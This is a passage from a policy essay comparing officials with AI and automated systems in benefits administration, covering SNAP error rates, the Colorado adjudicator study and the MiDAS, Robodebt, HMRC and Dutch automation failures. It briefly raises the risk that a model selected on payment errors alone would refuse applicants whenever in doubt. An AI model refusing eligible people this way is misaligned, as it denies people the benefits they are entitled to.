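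Chatbots also can't answer questions that depend on a person's account. About four in five callers to the Canadian tax agency ask about their own account, and neither the agency's chatbot nor GOV.UK Chat can open users' accounts. Staff answered most of those questions well, except on business taxes. François Boileau, Canada's taxpayers' ombudsperson, wants the agency to use chatbots more for answering questions online while people keep making the decisions on taxpayers' accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026). The evidence supports using chatbots more for online questions fairly well. An agency whose staff answer general questions as inaccurately as Canada's, and whose chatbot is as good as AI Answers, would probably misinform fewer people by sending those questions to the chatbot first.

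"Probably" is the best anyone can do at present, because none of these studies put the same questions to staff and AI and marked them in the same way. Studies that do seem to be very rare. An agency could run one in a few weeks:

1. Draw about 200 general questions at random from its call recordings and chatbot logs, including rare topics as well as common ones. That is roughly enough to tell a service with 80% accuracy from one with 90%.
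2. Have experts write down, before the test begins, what a correct answer must contain. They should also give the imaginary caller a few facts to reveal only if asked, such as a second job, because part of the skill is knowing what to ask.
3. Put every question to a telephone employee who doesn't know it is a test, to the agency's chatbot and to a leading public AI model. A further group of staff could use the chatbot while they answer.
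4. Rewrite all the replies in the same plain style, so that the markers can't tell whether a person or a machine gave them. Two experts then mark each reply as correct, incomplete, wrong or no answer, and note how much a person who followed it could lose.
5. Record how long each answer took, including the calls that nobody picked up.

The Canadian auditors' calls lasted 50 minutes on average, most of it spent waiting, so 200 calls would take about 167 hours. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds per answer on average, so it would need about 36 minutes for 200 answers.

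## Deciding cases: officials and AI models compared

Agencies know more about errors in their decisions than about errors on their helplines, because the law requires them to recheck a sample of decided cases in some programmes. The food stamp programme (SNAP) has some of the most detailed error figures in the United States, but people often misquote them.

### One in six, or 44%?

Pahlka testified to the Senate in January 2024 that one in six SNAP eligibility determinations was "substantively incorrect", and that counting procedural errors raised the rate to 44%. Magesh and colleagues instead treat all 44% as incorrect denials, although the federal measure also counts procedural errors.

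The US Department of Agriculture's figures separate wrong decisions from procedural faults. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from the department's Food and Nutrition Service, reports that reviewers found at least one fault in 44.5% of cases where a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits in fiscal year 2023.

| What reviewers checked | Share of cases with a fault |
|---|---|
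| The decision itself | 17% |
| Whether the notice was accurate and clear | 22% |
| Whether the state acted on time | 16% |
| Whether the notice went out on time | 11% |

The rows add up to more than 44.5% because one case can have several faults. About 17% of these decisions were wrong, which is roughly Pahlka's one in six. In another 27% or so, reviewers found a fault but did not find that the decision was wrong. Those faults can still do harm, since a household that never receives a notice may not realise it can appeal.

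Pahlka stretched the figure by applying it to all eligibility determinations, when it covers only decisions against a household. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, makes a bigger mistake when it writes that in the 14 states with rates above 50%, more than half of eligible applicants and participants have been wrongfully denied or cut off. Suppose 1,000 eligible households and 200 ineligible ones apply, and the state refuses 200 households, making some kind of error in 110 of those cases. Its official error rate is 55%, but even if all 110 households were eligible, it wrongly refused only 11% of the 1,000 eligible ones.

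The latest national rate, for fiscal year 2024, is 43.8%, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). South Dakota's rate was 7% and Georgia's was 82%. These totals don't show how many decisions were wrong in either state. For the same reason, the rise in the national rate from 23% in 2016 doesn't show that officials' judgement got worse.

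Even the 17% only approximates the wrongful denial rate. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, the reviewer checks whether the household's file supports the reason the state gave. As in the survey of unemployment denials, some households denied for a bad reason may have been ineligible anyway, which would make 17% too high. But reviewers contact the household only in certain cases, so they may miss a false record that the household could have corrected. FRAC also points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can deny the application for "failure to complete interview", and the denial counts as correct.

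### Wrong payments

When newspapers and politicians cite the SNAP error rate, they usually mean the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together but, like its counterpart for unemployment benefits, leaves out wrongful denials. It was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026).

The error rate is based on dollars rather than decisions, so one large mistake can outweigh many small ones. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) found that states misspent 11.7% of the money in 2023 but paid the wrong amount to 16.1% of the households in the programme. They overpaid 12.6% of households and underpaid 3.5%, not counting mistakes of $54 or less.

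By coincidence, that is also about one in six. Officials' decisions to refuse or stop benefits were therefore wrong about as often as the amounts the state paid, so Pahlka's broad claim is roughly right for 2023. But wrongly refusing or stopping benefits is the more serious mistake, because a family that gets nothing is much worse off than one that gets $60 too little in a month.

By value, agencies caused 57% of these payment errors and households caused 42%, for example by reporting their income incorrectly. Agencies were responsible for 82% of the underpayments but 53% of the overpayments, which makes sense because few people hide facts that would bring them more money. Income was the main problem in 56% of the errors by value. A language model would usually repeat mistakes that came from an incorrect form, as with Georgia's faulty wage records.

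Federal reviewers recheck some of the cases that each state has reviewed, which gives a rare measure of how leniently agencies grade themselves. Nationally, the recheck raised the payment error rate only slightly, from the 11.0% that states reported to 11.7%. But Idaho reported faults in 6.8% of its refusals and terminations, while the federal figure was 16.5%. An agency that tests its own AI model could be just as lenient, so it would need a similar outside check.

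The baseline also depends on the state. In 2023, Alaska paid the wrong amount to 55% of households and Idaho to 4%. A model that got 10% of payments wrong would be a large improvement in Alaska and a serious setback in Idaho. A vendor that compares its product with the national error rate therefore doesn't show either state whether the product would reduce errors there.

States will soon have a strong financial reason to reduce payment errors. As early as October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover entirely. FRAC notes that a state could reduce its payment error rate to zero by refusing every application. States won't go that far, but a state that chooses between AI models by their payment errors alone may end up with one that refuses people whenever there is doubt,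 so it should measure wrongful denials in the same test.

### Five error rates for one programme

Magesh and colleagues also give an error rate of 20–40% for the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system, which pays federal employees injured on the job. They cite *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The report contains several figures that measure different things. GAO's *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002) gives another figure, based on appeals.

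| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | Share of money paid improperly in 2006, as estimated by the Labor Department |
| 14% | Initial payments with a calculation error, in a 2006 internal audit |
| 28% | The same payments, plus those the auditors couldn't verify from the file |
| Over 20%, and 43% in one office | Payments that were inaccurate or undocumented, in five of the six district offices reviewed in 2006 |
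| 25% | Appealed decisions that were reversed or sent back, as reported in 2002 |

The 20–40% range seems to come from the reviews of district offices. If so, it includes payments that may have been correct but lacked the paperwork to prove it, so it isn't quite an error rate. In the internal audit of initial payments, half the failures were of this kind. The reviews covered six of the programme's twelve offices and are two decades old, so they are weak evidence of how the programme performs today.

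The 14% is the best figure in the table for comparing officials with software, because it counts a specific mistake in a specific task. It is also surprisingly high, given that a second, experienced examiner had to certify each initial payment. But the calculation isn't simple. If a worker returns to a different job and is injured again, the examiner has to work out what the old job would now pay and use the higher of the two wages. Some examiners paid people twice for the same period or deducted the wrong insurance premium. Rule-based software could prevent many of these mistakes without a language model.

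The department allowed each office to get up to 20% of payments wrong, and required only three of the five offices that exceeded this limit to take corrective action. Many of its 21 performance goals for district offices concerned speed, but none concerned the accuracy of payments. If such an agency then demanded near-perfect accuracy from an AI model, it would be holding the model to a standard it had never applied to its staff.

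The 25% isn't an overall error rate because, like the British tribunal figures, it covers only people who appealed, and a decision sent back to the district office for another look may turn out to be right. A quarter is still a lot, and GAO attributed these results to questions about, or problems with, the original decisions. But the figure is more useful for finding out what went wrong in those cases than for estimating how many other decisions were mistaken.

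### When officials disagree

All of these measures need someone to say what the right answer was. If the law allows only one answer, officials who disagree about the same case can't all be right, so their disagreement sets a minimum error rate without anyone having to say which of them was right.

The officials don't even have to see the same cases, as long as the agency assigns cases at random. Suppose official A refuses 20% of claims and official B refuses 50%. With random assignment and enough claims, both have had about the same mix of good and bad ones. If the correct share of refusals is 35%, each official must be wrong in at least 15% of cases. If the correct share is 20%, A could be perfect, but B must be wrong in at least 30%. Whatever the correct share is, their error rates add up to at least 30%. In general, if *r* is the share of claims an official refuses and *e* is that official's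 error rate, then

$$e_A + e_B \geq |r_A - r_B|$$

So the average error rate of these two officials is at least 15%. It could be far higher, because even officials who refuse the same share of claims can refuse the wrong people.

The argument fails if cases aren't randomly assigned, because an official who handles suspected fraud should refuse more claims than one who handles layoffs. It also fails where the law gives officials discretion, because two different answers can both be lawful. A claimant could still reasonably object that the result depended on which official handled the case, but that objection is about unequal treatment, not error.

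Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado differed so much that Magesh and colleagues had each one work both with and without the AI tool. Comparing separate groups would have taken more adjudicators than the agency could spare. Among questions written without the tool, the agency's quality reviewers strongly preferred those of most adjudicators to those of two colleagues. This measures how well adjudicators question people, not whether their determinations are right, but an adjudicator who asks worse questions will presumably decide some claims on worse information.

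Replacing fifty adjudicators with one model would remove most of this variation. It might not remove any errors, since a model that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent. The agency would also no longer be able to notice errors by comparing one adjudicator's refusals with another's. It could partly make up for this by giving the model the same case twice with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the claimant's name. If the result changed, at least one answer would be wrong.

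### A model and officials on the same claims

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies need clear benchmarks to tell whether a person or an automated system is more likely to wrongly take away someone's benefits. The Colorado study is a step in that direction. Magesh and colleagues used a secure test environment containing the state's real claims. They describe it as the first comprehensive one for evaluating AI in benefits administration, which suggests that such comparisons have been rare.

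Their model drafted follow-up questions but didn't decide claims. They built it from a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which the agency could run on its own secure system. They trained it on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Six quality reviewers and senior managers compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

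In 90 comparisons, they preferred the model's unedited questions 54% of the time and the questions the agency originally sent 31% of the time, with the rest tied. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The model is far weaker than those now available.

Adjudicators working without AI in the trial wrote questions that reviewers preferred to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, and also to the model's. So the model probably did better than officials doing their ordinary work but worse than officials in a trial. The trial adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, and they had no backlog to clear and knew that someone would judge their work.

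When an agency compares AI with its officials, a sample of past cases is a fairer baseline than a test given to a few good adjudicators without their usual workload. The test shows how well staff could do, but a model would replace the decisions claimants actually get, which adjudicators make with a full queue. The trial result also suggests that giving adjudicators more time might improve their work as much as a model would.

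### Following the rule and deciding well

Even if a model reached the answer that the written rules require more often than officials did, a sceptic could object that following the rules isn't the same as deciding well, because a good official knows when a rule produces an absurd result.

Suppose a mother who needs a SNAP interview calls her caseworker several times, but nobody answers and the deadline passes. A model that applied the rule would deny her benefits, and reviewers would mark the denial as correct. An official might try her number once more. The official would get no credit for this on a test that scores only compliance with the rule, so the test could make the model look better than it is.

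But the official may not make that call, and FRAC says applicants commonly fail to reach a caseworker. If officials make such exceptions for some people and not others, the exceptions also add to the disagreement between officials. Changing the rule so that the state can't refuse someone it failed to call back would help every applicant in this position, whether an official or a model decided the case.

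In many other cases, the exception is already part of the rule and the official overlooks it. GAO describes an examiner who ended an injured worker's compensation because the worker had turned down a job offer. The job turned out on appeal to exceed the physical limits caused by the injury, so the worker had been right to refuse it. The mistake cost the worker more than $83,000 in payments until the agency corrected it. The examiner only needed to compare the job's duties with the medical restrictions, which a language model might do well.

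The objection is therefore strongest where the law leaves the outcome to an official's discretion, or where a rule is bad and officials regularly soften it. An agency can check for bad rules by asking experts what the rule requires in each test case and whether they would defend that result to the claimant. If they would not defend it in 2% of cases, rule-following is a good measure of quality, but if the figure is 20%, the agency has a problem with its rules that a model that follows them more accurately could make worse.

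### Files that are too tidy

A second objection is that a test file already contains the facts, while much of an official's work is finding them. The evidence strongly supports this one. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators decided they needed to ask more questions in 87% of the claims. The researchers had chosen only cases in which the worker had quit, which tend to be harder than layoffs. But in cases like these, a model that had to decide from the first set of forms would often lack facts it needed.

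Checking payments against claims files can miss many improper payments, as the workers' compensation figures show. The Labor Department checked a sample of payments this way and estimated that it had made $703,000 in improper payments in 2006. GAO estimated that the department had discovered $13.3 million in improper payments that year, about 19 times as much, although some of the money dated from earlier years. One reason for the gap is that a file won't show that a claimant has gone back to work if nobody told the agency. Another federal audit found that other government records showed earnings for about 7% of the claimants whom the agency had classed as completely unable to earn a living in 2004.

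Either a model or an official could have scored almost 100% when tested on the same files and still paid all of those people. GAO's remedy was to match the agency's list of claimants against a national database of wages, which requires legal permission and a fairly simple program. For errors like these, access to better records matters more than whether an official or a model reads them.

An agency can compare officials and AI models even when facts are missing, because it can also test fact-finding. The Colorado study did this by comparing questions. In a fuller test, an actor or a second AI model could play the claimant and reveal some facts only when asked the right question. The agency could then score the final determination.

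SNAP's quality reviews could supply many of the cases. Each state reviews about 1,000 a year, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, a guide from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies. A state could give a model each file as it stood on the day of the original decision, then score both the model and the caseworker against what the reviewers later found.

Suppose caseworkers paid the wrong amount in 160 of 1,000 cases, close to the national rate in 2023, and that in 70 of them the household had given incorrect information. The model would probably repeat those 70 mistakes. If it avoided 60 of the other 90 but made 25 new ones, it would get 125 cases wrong, compared with the caseworkers' 160. Even a model that read every file perfectly would get those 70 wrong. The state could use this breakdown to separate the errors that better reading of the files could prevent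 from those that only better information could prevent.

This would work less well for refusals, because reviewers check most of them using only the case file. To find out whether officials or the model wrongly refused more people, the state would have to contact a sample of refused households and ask them what the file left out.

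## What happened when agencies removed human review

Several agencies have taken officials out of decisions about benefits and debts, or dropped a check that officials used to make, sometimes with disastrous results. None of these systems was a language model, but the cases show which mistakes a reviewer can prevent.

### Michigan with and without an investigator

Michigan's MiDAS program went live in October 2013 and issued fraud findings by itself until August 2015, when the state's unemployment agency switched that feature off, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). People accused of fraud had to repay their benefits plus a fine of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

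The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. MiDAS had started all of these cases and referred some to an investigator. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for cases with and without a referral.

| Who handled the case | Penalties reviewed | Share the agency reversed |
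|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review, in 2016, of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Public's *State review* explained at the time that these were only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, but Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, treats 93% as the error rate of the whole system. If the 40,195 cases include all of the earlier ones, the agency reversed only about three quarters of the other cases. The 85% is therefore a better figure for the computer acting alone, and the reversal rate for both groups together was about 70%.

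The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases they received may have been stronger or weaker from the start, and we can't conclude that investigators halved the errors. The agency also changed how it divided the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) listed more than 20,000 cases in the computer's group and about 28,000 in the group with some staff involvement. These counts differ from the August figures.

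The investigators may have done far better than the table suggests, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty, not those an investigator had cleared. Suppose the computer flags 1,000 people and 850 of them are innocent of fraud. If investigators clear 732 of the innocent people and penalize the other 118 along with the 150 guilty ones, 44% of the 268 penalties are wrong, even though the investigators prevented 86% of the false accusations. But if the computer mostly sent them its stronger cases, they could have approved every one and still been wrong 44% of the time.

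A reversal also doesn't mean that the person was entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they shouldn't have but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Fining them was wrong even if they had been overpaid. But the agency was reviewing its own work and had an interest in describing its mistakes this way.

### How MiDAS went wrong

MiDAS searched six years of records for mismatches between what workers and employers had reported. Workers claimed benefits weekly, but employers reported wages quarterly, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who, according to a lawsuit, earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided his earnings by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had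 been making $723.62 a week while claiming to be unemployed.

When a worker and an employer disagreed, the system treated the employer's account as correct, according to a lawyer who represented hundreds of the accused. Carmelita Colvin thought she had been laid off from a cleaning job, but her employer reported that she had quit, and the agency demanded more than $13,000 from her. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An investigator might have learned this in 2014 by telephoning the employer. By the time a judge dismissed the case, a sheriff's office had refused to hire Colvin because of the fraud charge and the debt.

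MiDAS also lacked records that the agency had. Robert Kester had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job, and it had refused him benefits for that reason, but MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway. Another man faxed his form to the agency, where it went into a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article based on judges' decisions and internal records, describes both cases. A reviewer could have opened the faxed form, but other documents had disappeared when the agency replaced its 30-year-old mainframe. The agency's consultants reported that staff struggled with those cases too.

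Claimants could have corrected many of these mistakes if they had known about them. MiDAS put a questionnaire in the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, many had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check the account, and in some cases the system never sent the questionnaire. If the person didn't reply, the agency's rules required a finding of fraud. A letter followed, but many people had moved. Those who heard about the accusation and called the agency rarely got through. In one month of 2014, about 90% of more than 260,000 calls went unanswered.

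An investigator free to weigh the evidence would presumably have noticed that silence is very poor evidence that someone meant to cheat, but investigators may not have had that freedom. MiDAS may not have decided some of the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself. In those cases, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote, the agency still applied its logic trees, which required a finding of fraud when someone didn't answer.

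Staff also used the faulty wage calculation. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the accusation was based on averaged wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Leaving those cases out reduces the reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%.

Some of the people cleared in this way may really have worked while claiming. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often wouldn't. This is a much fairer rule for a fraud accusation than the earlier one, which counted a worker's silence against them, but the reversal rate therefore isn't a precise error rate.

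The Michigan agency had laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud. This probably made things worse, especially for people like Colvin, whose case depended on asking someone a question. But the wage rule and the presumption of guilt did a great deal of damage even where staff remained, so correcting them would have helped people with or without human review.

By the spring of 2014, judges were overturning fraud findings because records were missing. The agency let MiDAS keep deciding alone for more than a year after that. In 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, and a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in January 2024.

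### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averaged wages too. The welfare department compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the annual totals their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer had listed the whole year as her period of employment, Robodebt would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, even after she lost her job. The department would then demand back benefits she had been entitled to.

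The department had compared these records for years, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the official inquiry's report on how Robodebt changed this process.

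The first phase covered 866,857 mismatches. At the old pace, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. The department instead made recipients go online and explain earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance staff's telephone number out of the letters.

If someone didn't reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. Pilots in 2015 had found that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would arise this way. Many people who did reply confirmed the annual total because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who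 had gone through it.

The inquiry concluded that removing "the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That is fair, but the officers had protected people mainly by collecting evidence. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax-office figures when a person didn't respond. An official who had to approve averaged debts under those instructions would have approved many false ones. The approvals would at least have slowed the scheme down. In September 2016 the department went from covering about 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers used to review in a year.

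The averaging rule was a bigger problem than bad data, because it could produce a false debt even from accurate tax-office totals. The system did also sometimes duplicate earnings when it failed to match employers' names. Officials knew about the rule's weakness, because lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging.

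According to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*, the Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019 and cancelled the existing ones in 2020.

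Robodebt settlement payments totalled about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how the automation works, and published rules that independent experts can check. It also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Although it blamed the removal of people, it didn't recommend that an official approve every automated decision. If experts had seen the averaging rule in 2015, they could have found its flaw without looking at individual cases.

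### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), dropped an important check but left its staff in charge of the decisions. HMRC pays child benefit, which people generally lose if they move abroad. It used Home Office flight records to find claimants who had left. These records had known faults. They included people who had cancelled their flights, and they missed the returns of people who flew out but came home by ferry or train. A family that flew from Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland could appear never to have come back.

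In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that people still worked in Britain, and took no action against those who showed them. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved this check to the end of the process because it had only temporary staff available and thought the check was too difficult for them. The government gave a different reason in an answer published by the UK Parliament (2025), saying HMRC left out the check "to streamline the process".

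HMRC suspended people's payments before asking them to prove that they lived in Britain. The figures below come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-record matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check before any suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Claimants whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
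| Suspended claimants later cleared | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

After complaints in October 2025, HMRC ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended cases and cleared 5,327 people. Had it done this first, those people would have kept their payments. But another 8,829 eligible people would still have temporarily lost theirs, so the lack of this check accounts for a little over a third of the mistaken suspensions.

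This is only a rough estimate, because the later check may have cleared some people who weren't eligible. It was more generous than the original one, and HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The flight search had also grown from one year to five, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only afterwards. The longer search made some absurd matches more likely, such as linking a claim to a parent's supposed absence from before the child was born.

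HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated process, made each decision to suspend payments. If so, staff suspended the payments of more than 14,000 claimants whom HMRC later cleared. They presumably followed their instructions, which treated a flight record as sufficient reason to stop payments.

That instruction did harm in the pilot as well. Even with the payroll check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped turned out to be eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because it found that 61% of the suspended claims were wrong, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. That rate gave HMRC good reason to write to people, but it should have given them a chance to answer before stopping their payments.

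Proving eligibility was also hard work. The pilot's form had 14 questions, but the rollout's form for travel to most European countries had 73, and HMRC had never tested it on anyone. People might have to find travel tickets, medical records, three months of bank statements and a letter from the child's school. Anyone who didn't respond could lose the benefit altogether.

When HMRC restarted the process in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, shortened the form and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. The delay probably protects eligible people more than the payroll check does, because those who answer in time lose no money even if HMRC was wrong to suspect them.

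### Assessors who can't change the result

In Australia's new system for home care, assessors still meet the older people they assess but can rarely change the outcome. An assessor interviews the person about mobility, memory and daily life, then enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses fixed rules to assign one of eight funding levels. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) confirms that this classification is automated for ongoing home support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that assessors may override it only in a few circumstances defined in advance.

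The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the override. But guidance issued in May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). The removal took effect that November.

Critics say the tool has given some people less support than they already had or clearly need. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, replied in parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because it depends on what assessors record (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because an assessor can record every fact correctly and still get a bad result if the rules give those facts the wrong weight.

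The complaints don't show how often that happens, or how often assessors would be right to overrule the tool. If the tool's rules are sound and assessors differ only in generosity, letting them override it would make funding depend more on which assessor visited. The department could find out by having assessors record the level they would have chosen, then asking experts to decide the disputed cases again without knowing which answer came from the tool.

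Instead, the department has let assessors reopen and amend their assessments. In The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, critics call this a workaround. Editing helps if the assessor entered something wrongly, but if the rule is at fault, it could tempt assessors to adjust the facts until the tool gives the result they want. An open override with written reasons would leave better evidence of where the rules fail. In June 2026, HelloCare (2026) reported on a bill, championed by the opposition senator Anne Ruston, that would restore the override.

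### Officials in the loop in the Netherlands

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud or demanded repayments far out of proportion to their mistakes. It did this to tens of thousands of parents, many of whom owed tens of thousands of euros as a result. Officials, and eventually judges, were involved in these cases but didn't protect the parents.

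People did much of the damage that Bhardwaj blames on a risk score and automatic repayment orders. The score selected applications for an official to inspect more closely. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so it was hard to tell whether the suspicion had any basis. Fraud teams also investigated childcare agencies they distrusted and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, including parents who had done nothing wrong.

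The repayment rule was harsh. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If a parent had received €10,000 but couldn't prove they had paid the last €300 of their own share, the authority could demand back the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so even parents who appealed could lose. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

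The risk score made matters worse by directing suspicion at particular families, and the authority's use of nationality in its checks was discriminatory. Even a perfectly accurate score would have sent parents with small gaps in their paperwork to officials who demanded full repayment, and a second official approving each demand would have applied the same rule.

Agencies in Michigan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands took or withheld money because people hadn't proved their innocence or eligibility. In the first three, they often did so when people hadn't answered at all. Someone in each agency had decided that this was acceptable. An agency can require better evidence before it stops a payment or accuses anyone of fraud, whether software or an official makes the decision.

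## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An official who reviews a program's decisions can correct its mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions. Critics such as Green, who think review gives false comfort, focus on the mistakes that reviewers miss. The mistakes that reviewers introduce are just as important, and become more so as the software improves.

### When review helps

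Suppose software gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the outputs that were right. The mistakes that slip past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and the reviewer's own mistakes make up (1 − *e*)*w*. The final error rate is therefore

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Without the reviewer it would be *e*. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more cases than he or she spoils, so *ec* has to be larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. Rearranging gives

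$$e > \frac{w}{c+w}$$

For a reviewer who catches half of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9.1%. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 1,000 cases.

| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 9.1% | 91 | 45 | 45 | 91 |
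| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The same reviewer, working equally well, removes 30% of the errors in the top row and nearly triples them in the bottom row. If an agency replaces its software with a much more accurate version, a reviewer who used to reduce errors could therefore start adding more than they remove. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes helps only if they spoil less than about 1% of the correct outputs.

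A reviewer who approves everything neither corrects the system's errors nor adds new ones, so the error rate stays the same, but the agency still pays for the reviewer's time.

Reviewing only some of the outputs can also make sense. The harsher of the two agencies in the earlier example got about 19% of its refusals wrong, but only 2% of its approvals. If software made those 1,000 decisions and the reviewer in the table checked everything, the 100 errors would fall only to 95. If the reviewer checked only the refusals, the errors would fall to about 75, and far fewer people would be wrongly refused money.

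For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the error rate if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right, so an agency can find out whether review helps by having experts check only a sample of overrides. To learn how many mistakes the reviewer misses, it also has to check a sample of the decisions the reviewer approved. Michigan's reversal rates of 85% and 44% can't show whether its investigators helped, because the rates leave out the people the investigators cleared.

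### Caseworkers with a chatbot

One experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), comes close to measuring both shares for language models in public benefits. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people get benefits. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

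| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the less accurate chatbots helped caseworkers a little. A caseworker who accepted every suggestion from one of the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%. Those who used their own judgement with these chatbots scored about 20 percentage points lower.

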